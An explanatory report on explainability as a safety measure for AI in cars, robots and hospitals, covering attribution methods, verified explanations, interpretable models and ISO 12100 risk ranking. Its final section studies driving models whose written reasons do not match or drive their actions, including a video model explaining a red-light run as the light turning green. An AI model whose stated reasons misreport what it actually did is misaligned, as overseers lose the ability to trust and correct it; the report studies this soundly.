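# Explainability as a safety measure for AI systems that act in dangerous physical settings

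## What an explanation is and how it could prevent an accident

Explainability is the field concerned with giving people or other programs information, called explanations, about why an AI system produced a given output or behaves as it does. The need for it comes mostly from machine learning, where engineers fit a model, often a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, to a large set of examples instead of writing the program's rules themselves. Nobody can tell just by reading those numbers why the model labelled one shape a pedestrian and another a signpost. Such models now steer cars, control robots and advise hospital staff, so a wrong output can injure somebody. Researchers and public bodies have proposed explanations as one way to reduce this risk.

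In an invented example, an automated car is travelling at 50 km/h at dusk when a man pushing a loaded handcart steps off the kerb. For one second, in which the car covers about 14 metres, its camera software labels him a stationary object. The software then labels him a pedestrian, and the car brakes. The man jumps clear, and the car stops past the spot where he was walking. At least five parties could use an explanation of the late braking, and they need different ones.

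| Who | Their question | When an answer is useful | What they can do with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineer | Which parts of the image, or which gaps in the training pictures, led to the wrong label? | During development, and again after the near miss | Change the model, the data or the speed at which the car may drive |
| Safety assessor | Does the software recognise people by features that will hold on other roads? | Before the car goes into service | Withhold approval or demand changes |
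| Runtime monitor (a program that watches the system in operation) | Is the evidence behind this label abnormal? | Within the second itself | Trigger braking or another safe state |
| Operator (a driver or remote supervisor) | Has the car detected the man, and will it stop? | Early enough to leave time to react | Brake or steer |
| Accident investigator | Would the car have stopped in time with the right label one second earlier? | Afterwards | Recommend changes to this system and similar ones |

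*Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) gives a longer list of users, which also includes insurers, courts and the people a decision affects. It sorts explanations by when they are given (before, during or after the decision) and by whether they cover a single output (local) or the whole model (global). An assessor deciding on approval needs global explanations, while an investigator needs both kinds.

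Their list does not include the monitor. *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel, 2019), the report of a research seminar on software that controls physical equipment, does include it, because it allows the recipient of an explanation to be a program. One working group at the seminar also proposed a strict definition, under which something counts as an explanation only if it makes a typical member of its target group understand the matter. The group's example is a satnav that directs a driver off the motorway and back on at the next junction. The log of traffic messages explains this to an engineer but not to most drivers, even though it contains the same fact (an accident ahead) as a small warning symbol on the map. Most technical work uses the word more loosely, for any output of an explanation method, so whether people understand that output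 has to be checked separately.

### Kinds of explanation

The simplest option is an interpretable model, which a person can follow directly. A small decision tree for the car might treat an object as a person only if it is over 1.2 metres tall and moving. If the man had paused at the kerb, anyone reading the tree could see why it missed him. Jia, McDermid and colleagues caution in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) that even these models become hard to follow once they have more inputs than a person can grasp. Interpretable models also tend to be less powerful, and developers mostly use neural networks for tasks such as recognising objects in camera images.

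For an opaque model, engineers use post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. The most popular type is feature attribution, which gives each input a score for how much it contributed to the output. One way to get the scores is to mask part of the input, run the model again and measure how much the output changes. A faster way is to calculate how sensitive the output is to a small change in each input. The scores form a saliency map when drawn over an image. For the car that braked late, the map might show high scores on the handcart and scores near zero on the man.

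In a worked example from intensive care, McDermid and colleagues trained two neural networks on the records of 1,839 hospital admissions to predict whether a patient would be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. When tested on 231 other admissions, the networks were almost equally accurate, at 86.5% and 87.1%. But an attribution method called DeepLIFT showed that the first network gave almost no weight to age, gender or ethnicity and more to things a clinician would consider, such as the depth of the patient's breaths and the ventilator's mode. The second gave noticeably more weight to age and gender.

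A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the input that would have changed the output. An example might be that the software would have labelled the man a pedestrian at once if the street lighting had been brighter. In a hospital, the explanation might describe the change in a patient's condition that would allow discharge. These explanations are most useful when the change is small, because it doesn't help to know that the car would have stopped in a completely different scene.

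Explanation by example points to similar cases. If the training pictures closest to the handcart scene all show parked trolleys, the engineer has a good idea of what is missing from the data. A related method looks for the training examples that most influenced the model. The direct way to find them is to delete an example, retrain the model and compare the results. This is impractical with large data sets, so researchers use mathematical approximations.

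An explanation can also be a reason given in words. Greenyer and colleagues imagine a passenger asking "Why is the car braking?" and list possible replies: the road ahead is in poor condition, there is a speed limit, or the car needs to reach the next exit lane. They note that the system has to analyse a model of its own behaviour thoroughly to pick the correct one.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

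All of those replies sound reasonable, but if the car is in fact slowing for the exit, the reply about the speed limit is false. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what the model actually computed, and plausibility is the degree to which it sounds right to a person. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. "The software responded to the glare on the wet road and ignored the man" sounds absurd, but if it is faithful, the engineer needs to hear it. Such explanations are probably the most valuable for finding faults, and a process that selects explanations for how sensible they seem will tend to discard them.

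An interpretable model's explanation is the computation that produces its output, so Jia and colleagues rate such explanations as more accurate than post hoc ones. LIME, a popular post hoc method, makes many altered copies of one input, records the model's output for each, fits a simple model to those results and presents the simple model as the explanation. LIME assumes that the simple model behaves like the complex one near that input. Where it does not, the explanation still describes the simple model accurately but misleads the user about the complex one.

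In the ventilator example, McDermid and colleagues observe that the first network's attributions fit clinical knowledge better. This makes them more plausible, but it does not by itself show that the DeepLIFT scores are faithful to either network. They also warn that presenting an interpretation as more rigorous than it is contributes to unjustified trust.

### Where explanations fit among safety measures

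Explanations can be placed in safety engineering's established ranking of ways to reduce risk, which comes from ISO 12100, the basic machinery standard of the International Organization for Standardization. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), the current edition, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm and risk as the combination of that harm's probability and severity. The moving car is a hazard to the man with the handcart, and the risk depends on how likely it is to hit him and how badly he would be hurt. Developers of critical systems often set out their reasoning about such risks in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

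ISO's method has the designer apply measures in a fixed order:

1. **Inherently safe design** removes the hazard or reduces the risk by changing the machine itself, for instance by limiting the speed and mass of a robot arm.
2. **Safeguarding** protects people from what remains. A typical safeguard is a gate that stops the arm when somebody opens it.
3. **Information for use** tells people about the risk that is still left, through signals, signs, instructions and training requirements.

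An earlier edition (ISO, 2003) gave the reason for this order. Features built into a machine are likely to keep working, whereas even good safeguards can fail or be violated, and people may not follow the information for use. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft of the next edition, repeats this in nearly identical wording and adds that information for use must not substitute for the other two. It also tells designers to allow for the relatively low reliability of measures that depend on skill or training. The draft failed in the vote, and a third draft followed in August 2026, according to *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*, a running account by the compliance firm IBF Solutions.

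Road vehicles have their own standards, but the argument for the order is about how measures fail, and it applies to cars as much as to robot arms.

A display that tells the operator what the car has detected is information for use. ISO counts this as a way of reducing risk but ranks it last, and it works only if the operator acts on it. An explanation can also reduce risk through design. If a saliency map shows an engineer that the software overlooks people behind large objects, the engineer can collect new pictures, retrain the model and lower the car's top speed at dusk. Pedestrians are then safer, although neither they nor the driver has read anything. An explanation that goes to a runtime monitor reduces risk through safeguarding. Assessors and investigators use explanations indirectly, by sending the designer back to change the design, the safeguards or the information for use.

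In the draft, the probability of harm depends on people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. An explanation shown to a driver during the event can affect only the last of these, while one that reaches an engineer months earlier can prevent the event.

The engineer's route is less dependable when it involves retraining a neural network. ISO's confidence in design measures comes from experience with machinery, where a gap too narrow for a hand stays too narrow, but a retrained network may miss something it used to detect. Lowering the top speed is much closer to what ISO has in mind, because it makes a collision less severe whatever the software gets wrong.

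### What has to go right

ISO's draft requires warning signals to come before the hazardous event, be unambiguous, stand out from other signals, and be recognisable to the people concerned. It also warns that too many signals can overwhelm people's senses and lead them to defeat the warning devices. An explanation has to do more than a siren because it must first identify what is wrong. Five things have to be true for an explanation to avert harm.

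1. **It reveals the fault.** A map that highlights the man, when the software in fact responded to the cart, hides the problem.
2. **It reaches someone or something able to act.** A perfect diagnosis in a log file that nobody opens, or on the screen of a passenger with no brake pedal, changes nothing.
3. **The recipient understands it.** For a monitor this means a format and a threshold that the program can process.
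4. **It arrives in time.** The ventilator attributions took a minute or two to compute on a modest machine in 2021, which may suit a doctor and is no use to a driver.
5. **It leads to an effective action.** The driver may understand the display and still swerve into the next lane, and the engineer may retrain the model without curing the fault.

All five conditions must hold at once, so an explanation can fail often even when each one is likely to be met. A standard user study that asks people whether they found an explanation clear tests only the third.

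### A requirement, or a poor substitute?

People disagree about how much weight explanations should carry, and the case for requiring them is strongest in driving. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) reviews the literature and concludes that explainability is essential for AI in vehicles to meet safety requirements, though it does not claim that explainability is enough. Developers need it to debug, regulators to audit and certify, and users to match their trust to what the car can do. The review sorts the uses into interpretable design, simpler models that approximate complex ones, monitoring, supplementary explanations and validation.

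Conventional safety engineering checks a system against a specification, but a learned model often has none. No one can write down in full, for example, what a pedestrian looks like. Jia and colleagues note that developers of medical AI often use human performance as the standard instead, though it varies between clinicians and from day to day. If tests cannot cover everything, examining how the model reaches its outputs provides a second source of evidence. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for a stricter version of this view, that high-stakes decisions should use only interpretable models. McDermid and colleagues disagree, arguing that a more powerful model may be worth some loss of explainability.

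The opposing view is that explanations are a poor substitute for testing and engineered safeguards. An independent emergency brake that reacts to any solid object in the car's path works without an explanation of why the camera software mislabelled the man, so it still works when that explanation is wrong, late or ignored. Post hoc explanations are approximations, and a convincing one may lead an assessor to accept a system that needed more testing. Some researchers who favour explainability partly support this view. Jia and colleagues conclude that explainability methods are valuable but not sufficient to assure safety, and McDermid and colleagues doubt that live explanations would be useful to drivers in practice.

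These positions are mostly about different recipients, so they conflict less than they seem to. The sceptical case is very strong against a display meant to rescue a driver in the last second, but much weaker against a tool that helps an engineer find a fault a year earlier. The main disagreement is whether explanations reveal faults that good testing would miss. The ventilator networks, for example, had almost the same accuracy scores but different attributions, so the explanations raised a question that the scores did not. A sceptic can reply that a better test, with patients from other hospitals and results broken down by age and sex, might have raised the same question and would have measured the errors directly.

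## Whether feature attributions show what the system computed

An attribution helps an engineer or assessor only if its scores match what the network computed. This is difficult to check, partly because an input's contribution can be defined in several ways. Three widely used attribution methods, gradient saliency maps, LIME and SHAP, each use a different definition.

### How the methods calculate their scores

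A gradient saliency map shows how sensitive a network's score for one class, such as "pedestrian", is to making a given pixel slightly brighter or darker. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, calculate the derivative of the score with respect to every pixel and use its size, ignoring the sign, as the pixel's value on the map. One backward pass through the network produces all the derivatives, so the method is fast. But when the score levels off, the derivatives are close to zero even at pixels the label depends on. A variant called Integrated Gradients deals with this by adding up derivatives along a path from a baseline image, often a black one, to the real image.

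LIME makes larger changes to the input. It creates many altered copies and fits a linear model to the system's outputs for them, with copies that resemble the original counting for more. The linear model's weights are the scores. For images, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, make the copies by greying out random combinations of patches of similar pixels. This method cannot explain some behaviour. For example, if a network labels a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tint, the presence or absence of a patch cannot explain the label.

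SHAP comes from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the inputs as players and the model's output as the winnings. Starting from a baseline with every input absent, one can add the inputs in some order and record how much the output changes as each one joins. The change depends on which inputs are already there, so the Shapley value of input *i* is the average over all possible orders:

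$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

Here *F* is the set of all inputs, *S* is any subset of *F* that leaves out *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the output when only the inputs in *S* are present. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

Lundberg and Lee show that only this formula gives additive scores with three properties. The scores add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output, an absent input scores zero, and an input's score never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more.

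The number of groups of inputs doubles with each extra input and passes a million at 20, so software has to work from a sample of them. Most models also cannot run with an input missing, so software often fills the gap with values drawn as if the inputs were independent. A car's camera and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) cover the same road, so this method creates many combinations that would rarely occur, such as a wall that only the lidar detects.

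### Two brakes with identical scores

Neither problem arises in a system small enough to calculate by hand. Suppose an emergency brake has two inputs, one from a camera and one from a lidar, and each is 1 if the sensor reports an obstacle and 0 if it doesn't. One design fires only if both sensors report an obstacle, while another fires if either does.

| Sensors reporting an obstacle | AND brake | OR brake |
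| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Camera only | 0 | 1 |
| Lidar only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Suppose both sensors report an obstacle, so both brakes fire, with the top row as the baseline. The camera can be added first or second. In the AND brake, adding it first changes nothing and adding it second changes the output by 1, so its average is 0.5. In the OR brake, adding it first changes the output by 1 and adding it second changes nothing, so its average is also 0.5. By symmetry, the lidar's scores are the same.

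More computing power would not change these values, because they are exact. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) lists the axioms behind the Shapley value. One requires the scores to add up to the change in output, which is 1 here, and another requires interchangeable inputs to receive equal scores. Any method that satisfies both axioms gives each sensor 0.5 in both designs.

But the designs fail in opposite ways. If mud covers the camera, the AND design can't brake, while the OR design still can. If the lidar mistakes road spray for an obstacle, the OR design brakes hard at motorway speed, while the AND design doesn't brake. An assessor needs to know which design the car has but can't tell from the scores, because they fairly divide credit for one output and don't predict what happens when a sensor fails.

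The tie depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the average over all four rows of the table, each sensor scores 0.375 in the AND brake and 0.125 in the OR brake. But a reader would have to know the baseline and work backwards from these scores to learn how a muddy camera would affect each brake.

A better fix is to score the pair of sensors as well. The pair's score is the output with both sensors, minus the output with each one alone, plus the output with neither. This gives +1 for the AND brake, which needs both sensors, and −1 for the OR brake, where either sensor can replace the other. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) points out that individual Shapley values cannot reveal synergy or redundancy, and describes extensions that include interactions.

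Even scores for pairs of features can miss interactions. *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (2020) gives the example of a majority vote, where the Shapley interaction value of every pair is 0. If a brake needs signals from at least two of three sensors, any pair acts like an AND (+1) when the third sensor is not triggered and like an OR (−1) when it is, and these values cancel. A reader who saw only the zeros could easily conclude that the sensors do not interact.

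The difficulty also arises with inputs that aren't yes-or-no. *Shapley Sets* (2023) considers a model that outputs *x*₁ + 2*x*₂*x*₃, where each input averages 0 but equals 1 in the case being explained. All three inputs get the same score, although changing *x*₂ or *x*₃ would affect the output twice as much as changing *x*₁.

### Do the maps change when the network does?

With a real network nobody has a truth table to compare the scores against, so researchers use indirect tests. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues describe two well-known ones in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In the first, they replaced the learned weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, until none were left. At each stage they compared the saliency map with the original. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a network to over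 95% accuracy on them, which it could reach only by memorising. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A map that depends on what a network has learned should look very different in both experiments.

Plain gradient maps changed when the researchers randomised the network's layers, and so did the maps from GradCAM, which takes gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map however many layers were randomised. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained network. In the handcart scene, such a method might draw a crisp outline of the man whether or not the network had detected him.

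After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of the network, the Integrated Gradients map still showed the outline of a bird, but the signs of its scores no longer matched those in the original map. The researchers conclude that judging maps by eye is unreliable.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the results of these tests depend on the images used. When the images contained several objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the correct object and passed the test because its maps differed from those of a random network. So a method that fails on one set of images does not necessarily fail on others.

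Passing the tests is also weak evidence, because a map could change with every change in the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. Researchers still use the tests as a first filter. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapts them to detectors, the type of network a car uses to locate people and vehicles. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the weight test to HiT, an image classifier designed to be interpretable, and finds low similarity between its maps before and after randomisation, which is the result needed to pass.

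### What nobody can infer from the scores

A more direct approach is to ask whether people can use the scores to predict the model's behaviour. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider whether raising a single input would raise the output, and whether the output depends on that input at all near its present value.

They treat the user's answer like a diagnostic test, with a sensitivity (the chance of detecting the behaviour when it is there) and a specificity (the chance of correctly ruling it out). Somebody who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets a sensitivity and specificity that add up to 1. The main theorem is that a user of SHAP or Integrated Gradients cannot guarantee anything better:

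$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus the average baseline output. It is linear if, when the model adds up separate effects, each input gets the score it would get on its own.

Attribution scores that satisfy completeness can fail to show how a model responds to an input, even when the model has only one. Suppose a model computes braking force from the distance to an object. Completeness requires the score for distance to equal the force at the current distance minus the average force over the baseline. Two models can match on both numbers, and therefore on the score, even though one brakes harder as the object gets closer and the other brakes more gently.

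The theorem applies only to classes of models flexible enough to behave one way near the current input and another way elsewhere, which includes neural networks but not linear models. It also concerns the worst case, which training might rarely produce.

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets, five tabular and three image. For 20 test examples per data set, they found the true answers by varying one input at a time and rerunning the network. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data sets, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images.

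The image experiments used digits, clothes and small photographs, and treated each pixel as a separate input. Engineers who look at saliency maps usually care about regions, so the result is only weak evidence about whether a highlighted region matters. It is also compatible with engineers having used attributions to find real faults, since an attribution without any guarantee can still be a useful clue if somebody tests it.

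Bilodeau and colleagues suggest choosing an exact question and then querying the model directly. They estimate that about 20,000 runs can test whether changing ten pixels by 5% changes an output by more than 1%, with perfect specificity and over 90% sensitivity, provided the output never changes faster than the input. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method suits checking a few suspicious inputs. For the two brakes, it means running the four rows of the table.

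### When attributions disagree

Two methods can give different scores for the same output even if neither has a programming error. Lundberg and Lee show that LIME's usual settings do not produce Shapley values. Bilodeau and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients generally did worse with an all-zero baseline than with one made of each input's minimum value, and they note that users cannot know the right baseline in advance. LIME's scores can also vary between runs on the same output, because it picks its altered copies of the input at random. Ribeiro and colleagues thought LIME was fairly robust to this randomness, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats it as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

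Attributions can also disagree when a network is retrained. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are strongly correlated, as camera and lidar readings often are, no ranking of them can be faithful to each network, stay the same after retraining, and put every pair of inputs in order. Two networks can be equally accurate while one relies more on the camera and the other more on the lidar, so a faithful ranking has to change between them unless it leaves that pair undecided. The core proof takes four lines, and the work includes a version checked by computer.

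If a feature ranking reverses after retraining, that doesn't prove the attribution method has failed, because each ranking may be faithful to its own network. But an assessor cannot apply the old network's attributions to the retrained one, even if their test accuracy is identical. Agreement between methods doesn't prove faithfulness either, because methods that share a baseline or a shortcut can share its errors.

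### Explanations that carry a proof

Some researchers have given up on scores in favour of statements that they can prove. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, define an abductive explanation as a set *X* of inputs that is sufficient for the output and contains nothing superfluous. If **v** is the actual input and κ the classifier, sufficiency means:

$$\forall \mathbf{x}:\ \Big[\bigwedge_{i\in X} x_i=v_i\Big]\rightarrow \kappa(\mathbf{x})=\kappa(\mathbf{v})$$

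In words, if the inputs in *X* keep their values, the output stays the same whatever the other inputs do.

This distinguishes the two brakes. The AND brake has one explanation, {camera, lidar}, because it needs both reports. The OR brake has two, {camera} and {lidar}, because either is enough. A matching definition covers what can change the output, which is either sensor alone for the AND brake and only both together for the OR brake. A safety engineer would recognise these as minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that disable a system. The tool has to list every explanation, because if it stopped after {camera} for the OR brake, nobody would learn that the lidar is a backup.

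Marques-Silva and Huang check all 16 input combinations of a decision tree with four yes-or-no inputs and show that three of the inputs together guarantee the output in question, while the fourth is irrelevant to it. They argue that Shapley values can rank an irrelevant input above a relevant one. A defender of Shapley values might answer that an input irrelevant to this guarantee can still affect the average, which is what the Shapley value measures. The guarantee is more useful to somebody who wants to know what the brake depends on right now.

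Nobody can check every possible image, so researchers use a verifier, a program that calculates bounds on a neural network's outputs for a whole range of inputs at once. They usually let each pixel vary only by a small amount ε. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes the basic procedure. It starts with every input feature in the explanation and goes through them one at a time, letting each vary along with those already removed. If the verifier proves that the output still cannot change, the procedure removes the feature from the explanation. Otherwise, the feature stays.

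Each of these queries can take exponentially long in the worst case, so verifiers usually stop after a time limit. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) illustrates the effect on explanations with a small nine-input network trained on breast cancer data. The verifier establishes that the first five inputs can vary without flipping the output, finds a change that flips it at the sixth, runs out of time on the seventh, clears the eighth and runs out of time on the ninth. The standard procedure puts inputs six, seven and nine in the explanation, although seven and nine may be irrelevant to the output. The paper's version labels an input "unknown" when time runs out and lets it keep varying in later steps. It then finds output-flipping examples involving inputs six, eight and nine, and leaves only the seventh as unknown.

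According to De Palma and colleagues, the strictest kind of verified explanation is hard to compute for networks with more than tens of non-linear units, the components that let a network do more than add up its inputs. Their method finds examples that change the output in networks with hundreds of thousands of these units. When a network with about 230,000 units classified a handwritten digit, the standard explanation was correct but unhelpful because it covered a large part of the picture. The pixels with proven output-changing examples covered a small part and pointed to a recognisable alteration of the digit.

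*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) acknowledges that verification queries do not yet scale to state-of-the-art models. The verifier is also software that can contain errors. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) point out that verifiers increasingly handle larger networks by analysing simplified versions of them, but that the verifiers able to output a checkable proof did not support this. They propose a way to combine simplification with proof output, and call the work preliminary.

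Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* that mistaking a stop sign for a 60 km/h sign is far more dangerous than mistaking it for a no-passing sign. Most verified explanations deal with whichever wrong label is nearest, but in their method, ViTaX, the user names the dangerous label. The program ranks the pixels by how strongly they push the network towards that label. It then searches for the largest group of top-ranked pixels for which it can prove that the network will still score "stop" above "60" even if those pixels all change by up to ε, in any direction. In a toy case with 16 inputs, it tries the top 16, then 8, 4, 6 and 5, and settles on 5.

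Wang and colleagues tested ViTaX on handwritten characters, German traffic signs and TaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's position from camera images as it taxis. They report that it improved fidelity by over 30% compared with existing methods. These tests are closer to driving than most faithfulness tests, but the guarantee applies only to one image, one wrong label and the selected pixels, with the rest of the picture unchanged. It doesn't cover a sticker that changes a few of a sign's pixels by much more than ε, or fog, which changes all of them.

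### Should dangerous systems use only interpretable models?

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 for avoiding these difficulties by using readable models instead of explaining opaque ones. If an explanation matched an opaque model on every input, it could replace that model. If it doesn't match everywhere, it is wrong for some inputs, and the user cannot tell which. Rudin also disputes that readable models have to be less accurate, particularly where the data consist of meaningful columns such as age and blood pressure. Many different models often predict about equally well, which makes attribution rankings unstable but also, she reasons, creates a good chance that one of those models is readable.

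The brake example supports her view. Anyone can read the one-line rule "Fire if the camera AND the lidar report an obstacle", and reading it settles the question that exact Shapley values left open. Jia and colleagues accept a conditional version of her view, that developers should prefer an interpretable model when it performs about as well as an opaque one.

Readable models are hard to use for perception. Kuznietsov and colleagues report that opaque methods now predominate in automated driving because they perform better at tasks such as image processing, though they note that some researchers doubt there is any trade-off between performance and readability. A decision tree that checks for objects "over 1.2 metres tall and moving" is readable, but a neural network usually has to work out height and movement from the pixels first. The tree's decision is then easy to follow but depends on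 measurements that nobody can explain. If an opaque detector misses fewer pedestrians than a readable one, requiring the readable one could lead to more deaths.

The same choice comes up in the design of the whole car. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) compares modular systems, which have separate components for perception, planning and control, with end-to-end systems, which turn sensor data directly into driving commands. Engineers can trace a modular system's mistake to a component, but errors pass from one component to the next and accumulate. An end-to-end system avoids some of this because training optimises everything for the final task, but it is harder to explain. Atakishiyev and colleagues think the end-to-end approach has safety advantages. Checking whether it does in a particular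 car requires comparing how often each design fails on the same roads, which explanations don't show.

Some models fall between the two extremes, such as HiT for images and neural additive models. A neural additive model runs a small separate network on each input and adds up the results, so a person can plot each input's effect. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* shows that this structure cuts the number of verification queries from exponential to logarithmic in the number of inputs. Neural additive models suit hospital records better than camera images, because a plot of one pixel's effect means very little.

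In a car, Rudin's argument for interpretable models is strongest for the part that decides how to respond to what the sensors detect. Developers can often write an emergency braking rule in a form that people can read or a verifier can check completely. The detector that supplies the rule's input will probably remain opaque for now, so confidence in the detector has to come mainly from measuring its errors. Attributions can suggest what to investigate further.

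## Whether the reasons given in words by driving and robot models match their actions

An explanation in words, such as "Slowing down for a pedestrian", is easier to understand than a saliency map, which takes some training to read. Anyone with the video can check that there is a pedestrian and that the car is slowing down, but not that the car is slowing because of the pedestrian. Whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it gives the actual reason for the action, depends largely on how the system produces its sentences.

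### Where the words come from

The simplest arrangement is a separate model that receives the same camera footage as the driving model and explains what the car is doing. The explaining model has no access to the driving model's computation, so it can only guess at the reason, as a passenger might. The guess will often be good, because most cars that stop at a red light stop because of the light. But if the driving model braked because of glare on the road, the explanation would give that reason only if the explaining model happened to guess it.

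Developers can also train one model to output a reason and an action together. Both outputs draw on the same network and on training examples that pair reasons with actions, so they will tend to agree in familiar situations. But the words are not an input to the action. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) excludes the driving model OmniDrive from its experiments because OmniDrive's planning component doesn't take the written reasoning as input. Deleting or reversing OmniDrive's text would not change where the car goes. If onlookers wrote the reasons in the training data, such a model also learns to write what an onlooker would write.

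Many newer systems write out their reasoning first and then generate the action. They are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take in images and text and produce movement, in these cases along with text. For a car, the movement is usually a trajectory, a list of points that the car should reach over the next few seconds. Here the text can influence the trajectory, because the step that produces the trajectory receives the text. But that step usually receives the images as well. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, write such a model as:

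$$\pi(a,z\mid o)=\pi(z\mid o)\;\pi(a\mid z,o)$$

Here *o* is what the model observes, *z* is the written reasoning, and *a* is the action. The last factor contains both *o* and *z*, so training can produce a model whose actions depend on the images and not on the reasoning.

Foutter and colleagues also define a strict version in which each step of the reasoning depends only on the step before, and the action depends only on the final step. The action then can't bypass the reasoning, but the final step has to contain all the information the car needs to steer and brake, even if it is only a short phrase such as "yield".

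### Six clips and a model that wasn't driving

Atakishiyev and colleagues tested the first arrangement with Video-LLaVA, a general-purpose model that answers questions about videos. They gave it six clips of 4 to 12 seconds, three from real roads and three from a driving simulator. When asked ordinary questions about the real-road clips, it gave correct explanations.

Video-LLaVA performed badly on the simulated clips. In one, the car turned right, but the researchers deliberately asked, "Why is the car making a left turn?" The model's answer was that the car was turning left to avoid a collision with oncoming traffic. Another clip contained no traffic light, but the model's answer to a leading question included a red one. In the last clip, the car drove through a red light, and the model's explanation was that the light was turning green.

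Atakishiyev and colleagues use six hand-picked clips to illustrate four combinations of action and explanation. A sample this small and selective can't give an error rate, and two of the three failures followed misleading questions. The red-light failure is more worrying because it followed a question that any passenger might ask.

| Action | Explanation | Example | Danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
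| Right | Right | The three clips from real roads | None visible |
| Right | Wrong | A right turn explained as a left turn | Little at that moment, but a supervisor might intervene needlessly, and the log will mislead whoever reads it |
| Wrong | Right | A car runs a red light, and the system reports that it should have stopped (suggested, not observed) | Serious on the road, though the report can lead engineers to the fault |
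| Wrong | Wrong | A car runs a red light, and the system reports that the light was turning green | Serious on the road, and the report hides the fault |

Atakishiyev and colleagues consider the last combination the worst because nothing prompts anyone to correct the error. But a car that runs a red light is equally dangerous to a person on the crossing, whatever the explanation.

A right action with a right explanation can also be dangerous, because an explanation in the table counts as right if it matches the video. Suppose a car stops at a red light only because the van ahead has stopped, but its explanation mentions the light. Both the action and the explanation count as right, yet the car may drive through the next red light when there is no van to follow.

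Video-LLaVA also had no part in the driving, so the test measures how well it describes traffic and provides no evidence about why the six cars moved as they did. A better model than Video-LLaVA might have explained all six clips correctly without making any of the cars safer.

### What happens when researchers edit the reasoning

When a model reasons before acting, researchers can edit its reasoning, keep everything else the same and see whether the trajectory changes. Manalu and colleagues did this with four driving models: AutoVLA, ORION and two versions of Nvidia's Alpamayo. They edited the reasoning each model had written for a scene, then had the model compute a new trajectory from the edited text.

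Some edits deleted the text or replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length. Others changed the decision, for example from moving left around a truck on the right to moving right around a truck on the left. Any change of wording can disturb a model's output slightly, so the researchers also tried a paraphrase and subtracted its effect. For comparison, they measured how far the trajectory moved when they blanked the cameras.

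The table shows the average distance in metres between matching points on the old and new trajectories. The two text columns leave out the effect of a paraphrase.

| Model | Driving data | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoVLA | DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.20 | 2.37 |
| ORION | DriveLM | 0.18 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA | PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
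| Alpamayo-R1 | PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | PhysicalAI-AV | 0.01 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

The trajectories planned by AutoVLA and ORION depended much more on whether some text was present than on what it stated. Averaged over both models, removing the content moved the trajectory about 16% as much as blanking the cameras did, while changing the decision moved it about 3% as much. Rewriting ORION's decision had no more effect than a paraphrase. This may be partly because ORION's planner works from an internal summary rather than the written words.

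Alpamayo-1.5 behaved in the opposite way. Deleting its reasoning changed the trajectory little more than paraphrasing the reasoning did, so the model could produce nearly the same trajectory without the text. But wrong text pushed the trajectory off course by 14% to 19% as much as blanking the cameras did.

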